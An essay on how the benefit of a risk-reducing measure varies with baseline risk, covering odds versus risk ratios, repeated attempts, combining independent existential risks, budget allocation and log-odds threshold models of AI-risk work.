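In 2020 the epidemiologist Suhail Doi and colleagues proposed that medical researchers replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. They pooled 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses and found no correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline. They took this as a sign that the odds ratio is "portable", meaning it carries over from one baseline to another.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020) objected in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* that pooling unrelated treatments can hide a pattern within each of them. They calculated the correlation between the odds ratio and baseline risk separately within 40,243 meta-analyses. In nearly half, it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Most of the correlations were negative, meaning that odds ratios tended to be lower where baseline risk was higher.

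That result is weaker evidence against the odds ratio than it looks. Xiao and colleagues included meta-analyses with as few as three studies, and with four studies a rank correlation exceeds 0.5 by chance about 40% of the time. Chance can also partly explain why the correlations tend to be negative. If extra deaths occur by chance in a trial's untreated group, they both raise the measured baseline risk and make the treatment look better.

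In a follow-up, *Odds Ratios are far from “portable”*, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) used 20,198 meta-analyses and reached the more modest conclusion that neither measure carries over to every setting, and that which one carries over better varies. They also argued that Doi's group had reasoned in a circle, because its mathematical examples assumed a constant odds ratio from the start.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats another argument from Doi's side, that a risk ratio of 2 cannot apply to a group whose baseline risk is above 50%, because no risk can exceed 100%, whereas an odds ratio can apply at any baseline. This is a good objection to using risk ratios for treatments that increase risk. It does not apply to a proportional cut, because removing a share of a risk always leaves a risk between 0% and 100%.

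Huitfeldt and colleagues object to the odds ratio on causal grounds. If a treatment saves exactly half of the people who would otherwise die, the odds of death fall by a factor of 2.25 in a group with a 20% baseline risk, but by a factor of 2.02 in a group with a 2% baseline risk. They prove that, if a treatment has any effect, having the same mix of responders in groups with different baselines is not enough to make the odds ratio equal.

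Some treatments might still follow a curve closer to a constant odds ratio. In *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) derived a model from the way drug effects level off at high doses. In their model, patients at moderate risk benefit most. Similarly, halving the odds removes the most percentage points from a risk of about 59%, lowering it to about 41%.

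This dispute matters very little for most published estimates of existential risk. Halving the odds removes 49% of a 2% risk and 44% of a 20% risk, which is close to halving the risk itself. The difference is much larger for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely. At a baseline of 95%, halving the risk leaves 47.5%, while halving the odds leaves about 90%.

### Reporting a benefit and predicting one

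Some philosophers think medicine relies too much on relative measures. Sprenger and Stegenga (2017), in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, argue that researchers should always use and report absolute ones. Part of their case is that relative figures mislead people. In the Helsinki Heart Study, a drug lowered the five-year rate of cardiac disease from about 4.1% to 2.7%, a relative cut of 34% and an absolute cut of 1.4 percentage points. In a later experiment, doctors were much more willing to prescribe the drug when they saw the 34% figure.

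The doctors in that experiment were not told the baseline risk, but knowing it may not help much. People in another study were told about a 50% risk of death and a medicine that would halve it. Only 28% worked out that treating 100 people would save 25 of them, and 48% thought it would save 50.

Their second argument comes from decision theory. A treatment is worth taking if the change it makes in the probability of a good outcome, multiplied by how much better that outcome is, exceeds the treatment's extra burden. This formula uses the change in percentage points, so someone who knows only that a drug removes a third of a risk can't decide whether to take it. A third of a tiny risk may not be worth the side effects. The formula for the value of reducing existential risk is based on the same reasoning.

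The argument is sound, but it applies only when the decision-maker already knows the change in percentage points at the relevant baseline. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of cardiac disease, and the Helsinki drug's side effects are as bad as a two-point rise in that risk. The patient should refuse the drug if it lowers everyone's risk by 1.4 points, but accept it if it removes 34% of each person's risk, which for this patient is 6.8 points. Percentage points are the right unit for the decision, but applying the trial's 1.4-point reduction to this patient could lead to the wrong choice.

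Meder and colleagues distinguish summarising a study's result from predicting what will happen elsewhere. A sensible procedure for prediction is to take the share from the study, find the local baseline risk, and multiply the two. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) applies this kind of procedure to lung-cancer screening, using a large American trial to estimate the effect in the population of a national health survey. Different methods gave similar risk ratios, but the one that did not use the survey population's own baseline risk underestimated six-year mortality by about 7%. An error in the baseline carries over directly to the estimated reduction in percentage points.

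Sprenger and Stegenga's third argument concerns causal strength. If a drug halves the risk of a heart attack, it also halves the risk of having both a heart attack and an unrelated migraine, although it does nothing for migraines. They consider this constant share misleading and prefer a measure that shrinks when an unrelated condition is added. But the constant share is useful for predicting catastrophes that require several things to go wrong, because halving the chance of one necessary step halves the chance of the catastrophe, provided the steps are independent.

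A better reason to prefer percentage points, from Colnet and colleagues, is that they are easy to average. Suppose an analyst thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and that a measure would halve it in the first case but remove only a tenth of it in the second. The measure would cut the risk by one point or two, so the expected cut is 1.5 points. The two shares average 30%, but the expected cut is only about 14% of the expected risk of 11%. Analysts who are unsure of the baseline should therefore convert each share into percentage points before averaging.

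Colnet and colleagues also prove that the risk difference is the only measure in a broad class that can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. The theorem requires that the effect in percentage points can be set independently of the baseline, and their own roulette example shows that some causes don't allow this. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) takes the more neutral view that outcomes depend on the same underlying facts whichever measure an analyst picks, and that the choice only affects how that dependence is divided between the baseline and the effect.

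### From patients to catastrophes

The causal part of this argument applies to existential risk even without medical data. A safeguard removes a fixed share of the risk from a threat if it acts after the threat arises but before its consequences occur, works equally well whatever produced the threat, and does no damage of its own. An analyst can ask whether a treaty or a monitoring system meets each condition, just as a doctor can ask whether penicillin does.

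Whether a measure removes the same share of risk from two baselines also depends on why the baselines differ. In the vaccine example, health workers encounter the virus more often than other people do, but the vaccine removes the same share of their risk because it acts on the same virus in similar bodies. A calm year and a crisis year might be comparable if the only difference is how often something goes wrong. There is less reason to expect the same share if the crisis year also brings new kinds of threats or puts more pressure on the people who operate the safeguard.

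The statistical regularity from medical trials carries over much less well to existential risk. The evidence in Cochrane's library is about drugs and other treatments, and there is no comparable sample of treaties or research programmes. Risk ratios are often fairly stable for drugs, but this is at most weak evidence that they would be stable for a licensing law.

Even in medicine, Huitfeldt and colleagues exclude death from any cause from their argument for risk ratios, because no drug is enough to prevent death in general, even if it is enough to prevent a specific disease such as rheumatic fever. Total existential risk is similar because it also combines several causes. Better disease surveillance, for example, would do nothing about a hostile AI system. The share of total risk removed by preventing one kind of catastrophe therefore depends on how dangerous the others are.

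Researchers may sometimes be able to estimate the share f from smaller events, without having to observe an existential catastrophe. They could count how often officers refuse a mistaken order in an exercise, or how often a surveillance system catches an ordinary outbreak in time. The estimate would still depend on the safeguard working as well against the largest threats as it does against common ones, which it may not.

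### Repeated attempts

The simple model also assumes that a measure gets one chance to stop one catastrophe, but a vaccinated person may be exposed many times. Suppose the vaccine blocks 95% of the contacts that would infect an unvaccinated person. A health worker with one such contact has a 5% chance of infection, but a worker with twenty has a 64% chance. Suppose instead that the vaccine protects 95% of people completely and does nothing for the rest. The chance is then 5% however many such contacts the worker has. Researchers could hardly tell these two vaccines apart from a trial in which less than 1% of the placebo group fell ill.

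A century may likewise contain many occasions on which a catastrophe could happen, such as a series of nuclear crises. If there are n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

r = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

The table shows what happens when a measure halves q from 1% to 0.5%.

| Number of attempts | Risk before | Risk after | Points removed | Share removed |
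|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 9.5% | 8.7 | 48% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | 24.0 | 38% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 17.3 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.7% |

With twenty attempts, halving the danger of each one nearly halves the total risk. With 300, it removes less than a fifth of the total risk, because often when the measure stops one attempt, another succeeds anyway. The reduction in percentage points grows until there are about 138 attempts, where the measure lowers the risk from 75% to 50%, and then shrinks.

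Across the table, the chance of survival rises to about its square root. When the risk starts at 95.1%, for example, survival rises from 4.9% to 22.2%, so the risk falls to 77.8%. None of the simple rules fits the whole table. Removing a constant share would cut this risk to 47.5%, and halving the odds would cut it only to about 91%.

These figures also change the comparison between high and low baselines. If the danger lasts only one century and the continuation value, C, is the same for both, the measure is worth twice as much with 300 attempts as with twenty, because it removes twice as many percentage points of risk. If every later century carries the same risk, the measure's value depends only on the share of risk it removes, and it is worth less than half as much with 300 attempts as with twenty.

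Whether a measure removes a fixed share of the risk depends largely on whether its failures are independent. A safeguard based on a scientific idea that may be wrong might have an even chance of stopping every attempt and an even chance of stopping none. It would then halve the risk however many attempts there are. With 300 attempts, each with a 1% chance of succeeding, that safeguard leaves a risk of about 48%, while one with a separate 50% chance of stopping each attempt leaves 78%.

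## When a measure removes a fixed amount

A programme that finds and deflects dangerous asteroids does nothing about engineered pandemics. If new biotechnology made such pandemics ten times as likely, total existential risk would rise, but the programme would stop the same asteroids as before. It would therefore remove about the same number of percentage points of risk, but a smaller share of the total.

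The case for fixed amounts rests on examples in which a measure closes one route to catastrophe and leaves the others alone. Suppose the closed route carried a 2% risk. If the total risk was 3%, closing the route lowers it to about 1%. If the total was 20%, it falls to about 18.4%. The measure removes 2.0 percentage points in the first case and 1.6 in the second, while the share it removes drops from 66% to 8%.

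This is compatible with the argument for proportional cuts, because a measure can remove a fixed share of the risk from the source it targets, as a vaccine does with one virus, while removing a roughly fixed amount of the total risk.

*.01% Fund* (2022), a proposal by Effective Altruism Forum writer Linch, describes risk reduction as both a fixed amount and a fixed share. The fund would support projects that could, if successful, lower total existential risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 points. One suggestion in the discussion under the proposal is to estimate a project's effect by picking one "channel" of risk and judging what percentage of it the project would block. For example, a project that blocks 5% of a 3-point risk would remove 0.15 points.

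### Where the extra risk comes from

The effect of a measure at a higher baseline therefore depends on what makes the baseline higher. The measure removes roughly the same amount of risk if the extra risk comes from other causes, but it removes more if the targeted cause is itself stronger. The table shows the effect of closing one route completely when the routes are independent, meaning that the chance of one catastrophe doesn't depend on whether another would happen.

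| Total risk | Targeted route | Other routes | Points removed | Share of total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1.0% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 20%, extra risk from other routes | 2% | 18.4% | 1.6 | 8% |
| 20%, extra risk from the targeted route | 19.2% | 1.0% | 19.0 | 95% |
| 20%, extra risk from both | 13.8% | 7.2% | 12.8 | 64% |

In the last row, every route is about seven times as dangerous as in the first row, but the share removed barely changes. The proportional rule works for total risk in that case because the mix of dangers stays the same.

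The test is useful when people disagree about the total, because knowing how far apart their totals are isn't enough to predict how much risk each would expect a programme to remove. A colleague might accept all of Ord's figures except the one for unaligned AI, and put that risk at 1% instead of 10%. This would lower the total from about 17% to about 8%. If the risks are independent, a programme that halved the pandemic risk would remove 1.4 percentage points on Ord's figures and 1.6 on the colleague's. A programme that halved the AI risk would remove 4.6 points on Ord's figures and only 0.5 on the colleague's.

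If the danger is confined to this century and both people expect the same future after it, Ord should value the pandemic programme slightly less than the colleague does, even though he thinks the century is twice as dangerous. If each expects their own estimate of total risk to apply in every century, Ord should value the programme less than half as much as the colleague does, because under constant risk only the share removed matters.

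A measure can't remove more risk than comes from the route it addresses, which is usually much less than the total baseline risk. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%*, a forum question about how much to pay for a reduction of that size, uses this limit to set priorities. Ord puts the asteroid risk this century at about 1 in 1,000,000. If removing 0.01 percentage points of existential risk is worth some sum of money, removing the entire asteroid risk is worth only 1% of that sum. Ord's estimate for climate change is about 1 in 1,000, so work on it could be worth at most ten times the sum.

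Because of this limit, it is safer to assume the same fixed reduction at a higher baseline than at a lower one. Other dangers can grow while the risk from one route stays at 2%. But anyone who puts the total risk at 1% must put the risk from that route below 2%, so the reduction must be smaller too.

### The chance of surviving everything else

Closing the 2% route removed only 1.6 points when the total was 20% because preventing one catastrophe saves the future only if no other catastrophe happens. If the risks p₁, p₂, … pₙ are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

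S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Cutting p₁ by d adds d to the first factor and leaves the others unchanged. Total risk therefore falls by

d × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

which is d times the chance of surviving all the other risks. In the example, the other routes carried a risk of 18.4%, so the cut was 2 × 0.816, or about 1.6 points.

A comment on *.01% Fund* shows how large this correction can become. Suppose there is a 1% risk of a biological catastrophe in 2030. If nothing else threatens humanity, eliminating that risk raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain of one percentage point. If a 99% risk from AI follows in 2040, eliminating the biological risk raises the chance of survival from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of 0.01 points. If eliminating the biological risk cost $10 billion (an invented price), each 0.01 points would cost $100 million in the first case, within the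 fund's range, and $10 billion in the second, ten times the fund's upper limit.

The commenter would prefer to measure the factor by which a project multiplies the chance of survival, which is about 1.01 in both cases. That factor doesn't depend on the other risks, so people who disagree about AI can still agree on it. It also ranks projects in the same order as percentage points of total risk do, because every project starts from the same overall chance of survival. The factor is less useful for deciding whether to fund any of these projects instead of something like malaria nets. Going from 0.99% to 1% secures a hundredth as much of the expected future as going from 99% to 100%, so someone who expects an AI catastrophe should be willing to pay correspondingly less for the same factor.

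The correction also complicates the idea of a risk's contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay by four forum writers, quotes Ord as writing that the importance of an existential risk is usually the amount it contributes to total risk. In the commenter's example, total risk is 99.01%. Eliminating the biological risk alone removes 0.01 percentage points, and eliminating the AI risk alone removes 98.01. The remaining 0.99 points are the probability that both catastrophes would strike, which only the two projects together can remove.

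When risks are small, this overlap hardly matters. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* explains that adding the chances of two independent events, each with probability p, overstates the chance of at least one by p². Adding two 1% risks gives 2%, close to the true 1.99%, but adding the chances of tails on each of two coin flips gives 100%, when the true chance of at least one tails is 75%.

### Dividing a budget

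The product rule also affects how a funder should divide money among risks. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best division and tested whether people choose it. In their model, a decision-maker splits a fixed budget among several independent risks to maximise the chance of surviving them all. Each risk has a baseline chance of survival, s, and an "addressability", a, which is how much each dollar adds to that chance.

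Spending one more dollar on reducing a risk multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + a/s. The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a. As spending raises s, the ratio for that risk rises until it equals the next lowest, and further spending should be divided between the two risks to keep their ratios equal.

For example, suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Suppose also that the budget is $100 million, and each $10 million spent on either risk adds 4 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. The best division puts $75 million into the first risk and $25 million into the second, which raises both chances to 50% and the chance of surviving both risks to 25%. An even split gives 24%, and spending everything on the second risk gives 16%, although all three plans add a total of 40 points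 to the two individual chances.

Elga and colleagues give a more surprising example, in which the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). Yet the worse project removes 40 points of its risk, or two-thirds, while the better one removes 5 points, or about a twentieth. Anyone who looked at the two projects separately would probably choose the wrong one, whether they compared amounts or shares.

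To see how people handle such choices, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked them to imagine running an organisation that fights existential risk. Each person received six problems from a set of 120 and, in each, divided $100 million among three possible disasters. After excluding people who failed a check question, the researchers had 2,072 participants: 783 in the first experiment, and 797 and 492 in two versions of a second.

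Participants rightly gave more money to risks that were more addressable, meaning that they responded better to spending, but gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. When Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers, the weight on the chance of survival was 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the best allocations. The weight on addressability was much closer to ideal, at 2.39 compared with 2.98. Participants also divided the money too evenly, although averaging may exaggerate this, because if two people each back a different risk, their average looks like one person splitting the money.

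The second experiment described how much each project would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of one. One version also gave participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding the disaster. Neither version helped, and the weight on survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. Of the participants who saw the factor, 59% failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other version.

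One of the statistical tests in the paper can't support the conclusion that wording makes little difference. It compares average allocations between versions, but the three allocations in each problem always add up to 100%, so their average is one third in every version, however people divide the money. The correlations between allocations in the first experiment and the two later versions, which were 0.83 and 0.90, are better evidence.

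Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of separate projects. Decision-makers would then not have to do the multiplication themselves. Elga and colleagues caution that their participants were laypeople, not policymakers. They also caution that real projects usually bring diminishing returns, whereas in the model every dollar spent on a risk has the same effect.

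### When the correction matters

After Elga posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo objected in a comment that its sample problem was extreme. The three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all of them. Grilo thinks the chance of surviving the near-term risks of human extinction is close to 100%. If so, the total gain from separate projects is close to the sum of their individual gains, and, ignoring diminishing returns, a funder should spend everything on the risk that a dollar reduces by the most percentage points.

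Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and added that Ord notes this too, in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. (*A critique of The Precipice*, which faults other parts of Ord's chapter on comparing risks, calls its mathematics of combined risks "very solid" and says that it brings out some counterintuitive results.) Grilo replied that the risks don't even have to be close to zero, and that 10% is low enough. If two risks r₁ and r₂ fall by d₁ and d₂, the chance of survival rises by

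(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂.

When neither risk is above 10%, both bracketed terms are at least 0.9. The last term is negligible for small cuts, so the total is close to d₁ + d₂.

Elga answered that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small cut to the larger risk does 10% more good than an equal cut to the smaller one. If the chance of surviving the larger risk is 80% instead, cutting that risk does about 24% more good. Elga accepted that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

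On Ord's figures, by the same calculation, a percentage point off the AI risk is worth only about 7% more than a point off the pandemic risk. That difference is surely much smaller than the uncertainty about how many points a given project would remove. But for someone who puts the AI risk at 90%, a point off it is worth nearly ten times as much as a point off the pandemic risk. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies this to individuals, using illustrative risks of 90% from AI, 10% from biology and 1% from asteroids. Its rule is to choose the field with the highest d/(1 − p), where p is the risk and d is the amount by which a career would reduce it. With those figures, a person would have to remove nine times as many points of biological risk as of AI risk to justify choosing biology.

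When risks are high, eliminating one also makes eliminating the others much more valuable. Suppose there are two independent risks of 90%. Eliminating one raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, and eliminating the other then raises it from 10% to 100%. With two risks of 2%, the gains are almost equal, at 1.96 and 2 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI is very likely to destroy humanity should therefore expect biosecurity work to matter mainly if AI safety work succeeds.

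### Routes that affect one another

All of this assumes the risks are independent. With two independent 10% risks, the total is 19%, and eliminating one lowers it by 9 percentage points. If the two catastrophes would never strike in the same circumstances, the total is 20%, and eliminating one lowers it by the full 10 points. If they would always strike together, the total is 10%, and eliminating only one doesn't lower it at all. A reader of the *.01% Fund* discussion asked why the biological example didn't lower total risk from 100% to 99%. It would have if the biological and AI catastrophes could never coincide.

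Ordinary hazards can occur together more or less often than they would if they were independent. Hazards often make each other worse, but in *Multi-hazard dependencies can increase or decrease risk*, Hillier, Matthews and colleagues (2020) used records of damage to a rail network to show that some tend not to occur in the same season, and that ignoring this overstates the worst case. Epidemiologists have faced a similar problem in deciding whether the effects of separate causes of a disease add or multiply. Pearce and Greenland (2022) quote an objection from cancer research that both models are too simple to describe the actual sequence of biological events.

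*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises treating AI, pandemics and nuclear war as nearly separate problems. The forum's entry *Compound existential risk* gives an example of how risks can be connected, in which climate change might increase international tension and so set off a race to build AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that climate change carries a direct risk of 0.1% and also raises the AI risk from 9% to 10%. Preventing it would remove about 1.1 percentage points, more than ten times its direct contribution. If AI were a tenth as dangerous, and climate change raised that risk from 0.9% to 1%, preventing climate change would remove only about 0.2 points. The amount removed depends partly on how dangerous AI is, so it is not fixed.

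Closing one route can also increase the risk from another. If terrorists who can't obtain one pathogen turn to a different one, blocking the first removes less risk than the product rule predicts.

Two risks can be linked in an analyst's beliefs even if neither causes the other. A reader of *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* pointed out that some uncertainties, such as whether humanity would recover from a collapse of civilisation, affect several risks at once. The post's author replied that doubts about AI and doubts about pandemics are probably unrelated. But someone might think humanity is equally likely to be careful or careless with all new technology. Suppose carelessness means a 2% biological risk and a 90% AI risk, and carefulness means neither. The biological risk then averages 1%, and the chance of surviving AI averages 55%. Multiplying these averages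 suggests that eliminating the biological risk would reduce total risk by 0.55 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.1 points, because the biological risk exists only in the world where AI will probably destroy humanity anyway.

Unlike a measure that closes a single route, one that acts on a shared cause can reduce the risk on several routes at once. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of total existential risk, a figure that covers several dangers such a war could worsen. If peace removed a tenth of the risk on every route, total risk would fall by about a tenth whether it started at 3% or 20%, whichever routes supplied the extra risk. But if peace did nothing about accidents in AI development, a higher risk from those accidents would not increase the reduction.

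## When work counts only past an unknown threshold

A levee keeps a town dry only if it is higher than the worst flood. Nobody knows in advance how high that flood will be, and an extra metre of wall saves the town only if the water peaks within that metre. Some people think about AI risk in the same way. In their view, humanity survives if its methods for controlling powerful AI are good enough by the time it needs them, and nobody knows how good those methods must be.

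In a threshold model of this kind, the same improvement in quality can remove a fixed amount of risk, remove a fixed share of it, or divide the odds of catastrophe by a constant factor, depending on where people think the threshold might lie.

### Odds, log-odds and bits

The odds of catastrophe are r / (1 − r), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% risk means odds of 1:4, a 50% risk means 1:1, and a 99% risk means 99:1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 they are measured in bits, and halving the odds lowers the log-odds by one bit. A 50% risk is 0 bits, a 20% risk is −2 and an 80% risk is +2. The scale has no upper or lower limit. A 1% risk is about −6.6 bits and a one-in-a-million risk is about −20.

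A log-odds shift lowers the risk by the same number of bits whatever the baseline. Dividing the odds by k takes the risk from r to

r / (r + k × (1 − r)).

For one bit, k is 2 and the new risk is r / (2 − r). A one-bit shift is the same size whether we count survival or catastrophe, because switching between them inverts the odds and only changes the sign of the log-odds. The size of a change measured as a share depends on which outcome we count.

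### Counting progress in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In his fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the head of a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries doesn't take security seriously. An investor suggests that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. A security expert replies that improvements like this multiply the odds. If the odds against success are 1,000,000:1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

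Reaching 10% would take more than seven improvements of that size. If a project starts with a 15% chance, one fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that chance to about 47%.

In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to humanity. He thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone, so even a project that doubled the chance of survival would leave it near 0%. He proposed measuring progress in humanity's log-odds of survival, which would credit such a project with one bit, and called this attitude "dying with dignity". He published the proposal on April Fools' Day, but one response, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), treats most of it as serious and says he had made the same points on other days.

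That response accepts maximising log-odds as the goal and objects only to the slogan, which its author found depressing. In the comments, one reader wasn't sure what the log-odds part added. Another suggested that people can often tell which of two plans is better even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, and that measuring in a different unit lets them act on that judgement.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit for a different reason. He thought it would help people with very different baselines agree. Suppose he puts the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and researchers then solve a problem they both consider very important. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10%, and Yudkowsky's to 98%. The two may still agree about how much the solution helped and disagree only about how likely humanity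 was to fail anyway.

Both changes are roughly one bit. Going from 20% to 10% moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:9, which is 1.17 bits. Going from 99% to 98% moves them from 99:1 to 49:1, which is 1.01 bits. A shift of exactly one bit would lower Christiano's figure to 11.1% and Yudkowsky's to 98.02%. The two simpler rules would lower Yudkowsky's figure much further. Removing ten percentage points would leave it at 89%, and removing half the risk would leave it at 49.5%.

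One reader compared this to a combination lock with an unknown number of dials. Learning the first digit rules out nine in ten combinations, which provides 3.3 bits of information whether the lock has three dials or ten. The comparison works only while success is unlikely. Each digit multiplies the chance of guessing the combination by ten. When that chance is one in a thousand, this also multiplies the odds by about ten. But the last digit raises the chance from one in ten to certainty, which is an infinite increase in log-odds.

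### From a threshold to a pattern

Christiano's example illustrates a constant shift in log-odds but doesn't explain why we should expect research to produce one. Thomas Kwa, another participant in the discussion, sketched a reason.

Let q be the quality that humanity's methods will reach without a given project, and let T be the unknown threshold. Catastrophe happens if T is above q, so the baseline risk, r, is the probability that T > q. If the project raises quality by a, the risk becomes the probability that T > q + a. The risk therefore falls by the probability that the threshold lies between q and q + a. Outside that range the project doesn't change the outcome, because either humanity would have survived anyway or the improvement is too small to prevent catastrophe.

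How that probability changes with the baseline depends on the distribution of T.

Suppose the worst flood of the century is equally likely to peak at any height from 0 to 10 metres. Then each extra metre of levee removes ten percentage points of risk, whether the levee is already two metres high or eight. With a uniform distribution like this one, each unit of work removes a fixed amount of risk until the levee reaches ten metres and no risk is left.

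If instead a wall of h metres fails with probability (1/2)^h, each extra metre halves the risk. Going from one metre to two lowers it from 50% to 25%, and going from five to six lowers it from about 3.1% to 1.6%. The unknown threshold here follows an exponential distribution, which makes the cut in risk proportional.

The third possibility is a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and resembles the normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails. The risk is then

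r = 1 / (1 + 2^((q − m)/b)),

where m is the median threshold and b measures how spread out the distribution is. Dividing r by 1 − r gives the odds, which simplify to 2^((m − q)/b). Raising q by a divides those odds by 2^(a/b), a factor that contains neither q nor m. The project therefore has the same effect in bits, a/b, however far humanity has got and wherever the threshold probably lies.

This would explain how an optimist and a pessimist could agree despite having different values of m, since m drops out. They must be equally uncertain about the threshold, though, because b remains.

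Optimists and pessimists may well disagree about how many bits the same work is worth. In another comparison from the same discussion, the survivors of a plane crash swim west towards a shore at an unknown distance. The optimist expects it within a few miles and the pessimist expects it a thousand miles away, though both know how far they have swum. Someone who expects a thousand miles is probably unsure by hundreds of miles, and might have a b of 100 miles where the optimist's is one. Swimming another mile is then worth a whole bit to the optimist and a hundredth of a bit to the pessimist. The effect is smaller when the difference in uncertainty is smaller. If Yudkowsky's distribution were twice as wide as Christiano's, a discovery worth one bit to Christiano would be worth half a bit to Yudkowsky, and would lower his estimate from 99% to 98.6%.

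### Halving the odds at different baselines

The table shows the effect of one bit.

| Risk before | Risk after | Points removed | Share of risk removed | Chance of survival multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.5 | 50% | 1.005 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 | 44% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 17% | 1.67 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 1% | 1.98 |

When the baseline risk is low, halving the odds nearly halves the risk, because the two numbers are almost equal. When the baseline risk is very high, halving the odds nearly doubles the chance of survival. In between, it does neither. At 50%, for example, it cuts the risk by a third and raises the chance of survival by a third.

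The choice between a log-odds shift and a proportional cut therefore matters mainly to people who think catastrophe is more likely than not. Halving a 99% risk, for example, requires improving the odds of avoiding catastrophe about a hundredfold, or 6.7 bits.

### What a bit is worth

If the danger is confined to this century, only the number of percentage points removed matters. That number rises with the baseline risk, r, up to a point and then falls. For a small shift, it is proportional to r × (1 − r), which is greatest at a baseline of 50%. For a whole bit, the peak is at about 59%, because the most valuable shift starts as far above 50% as it ends below. A bit is worth about nine times as much at a baseline of 20% as at either 2% or 99%.

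Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion about his own effort. He wrote that he had worked hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where the curve is steepest, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

If every later century carries the same risk, the value of a cut depends only on the share of risk it removes. One bit is then worth v × (1 − r) / (2 − r), where v is the value of a century. This falls slightly over the range of most published estimates, from 0.50v at a baseline of 1% to 0.44v at 20%. It falls further at higher baselines, to 0.33v at 50% and 0.01v at 99%. A proportional cut would be worth the same at every baseline, so in this model the log-odds rule makes work worth slightly less to pessimists, and much less to extreme ones.

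If N dangerous centuries are followed by safety, the main part of the value of a small shift is proportional to r × (1 − r)^N, where r is the baseline risk per century. That part is largest when r is 1/(N + 1), which is 33% for two dangerous centuries and about 17% for five. For a proportional cut, the peaks were at 50% and 20%.

These results assume that the work improves the odds in only one century, but an advance in knowledge might last. Adam Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), considers an intervention that permanently halves a constant yearly risk of extinction, p. The expected future grows from 1/p years to 2/p, a gain of 2 years if the risk was 50% a year and 100 years if it was 1%. By the same method, permanently halving the odds of extinction gains 1/p − 1 years, which is 1 year at 50% and 99 years at 1%. A permanent improvement is therefore worth far more when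 the baseline risk is low, whether it halves the risk or the odds. An improvement lasting one century, however, is worth about the same at any low baseline.

The peak near 50% also explains why Yudkowsky could use the same curve to give seemingly opposite advice. In the drone dialogue, the security expert wants to give up on the hopeless company and put effort elsewhere. Five years later, Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working on a problem he considered nearly hopeless. There are alternatives to the company, such as a rival project under a better leader, and adding one bit to a 15% chance of success raises it by far more percentage points than adding one bit to a one-in-a-million chance. Humanity has no rival project, so every option starts from the same baseline, and the one that adds the most bits also adds the most percentage points.

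### If the distribution is a guess

Nobody has measured the distribution of the threshold for surviving advanced AI, or for any other existential risk. The logistic shape is an assumption, and much of its popularity comes from mathematical convenience. Howes explains that statisticians use log-odds largely because they are the natural parameter of the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single yes-or-no outcome. He quotes Paul Allison's remark that this doesn't make log-odds more likely to represent the real world than the alternatives.

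For five distributions, the table below shows how an improvement that would lower a 20% risk to 10% affects the risk at other baselines. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal and the logistic, but extreme values are far more likely.

| Distribution of the threshold | 2% falls to | 50% falls to | 99% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 40% | 89% |
| Exponential | 1% | 25% | 49.5% |
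| Normal | 0.6% | 33% | 97.0% |
| Logistic | 0.9% | 31% | 97.8% |
| Cauchy | 1.8% | 17% | 98.9% |

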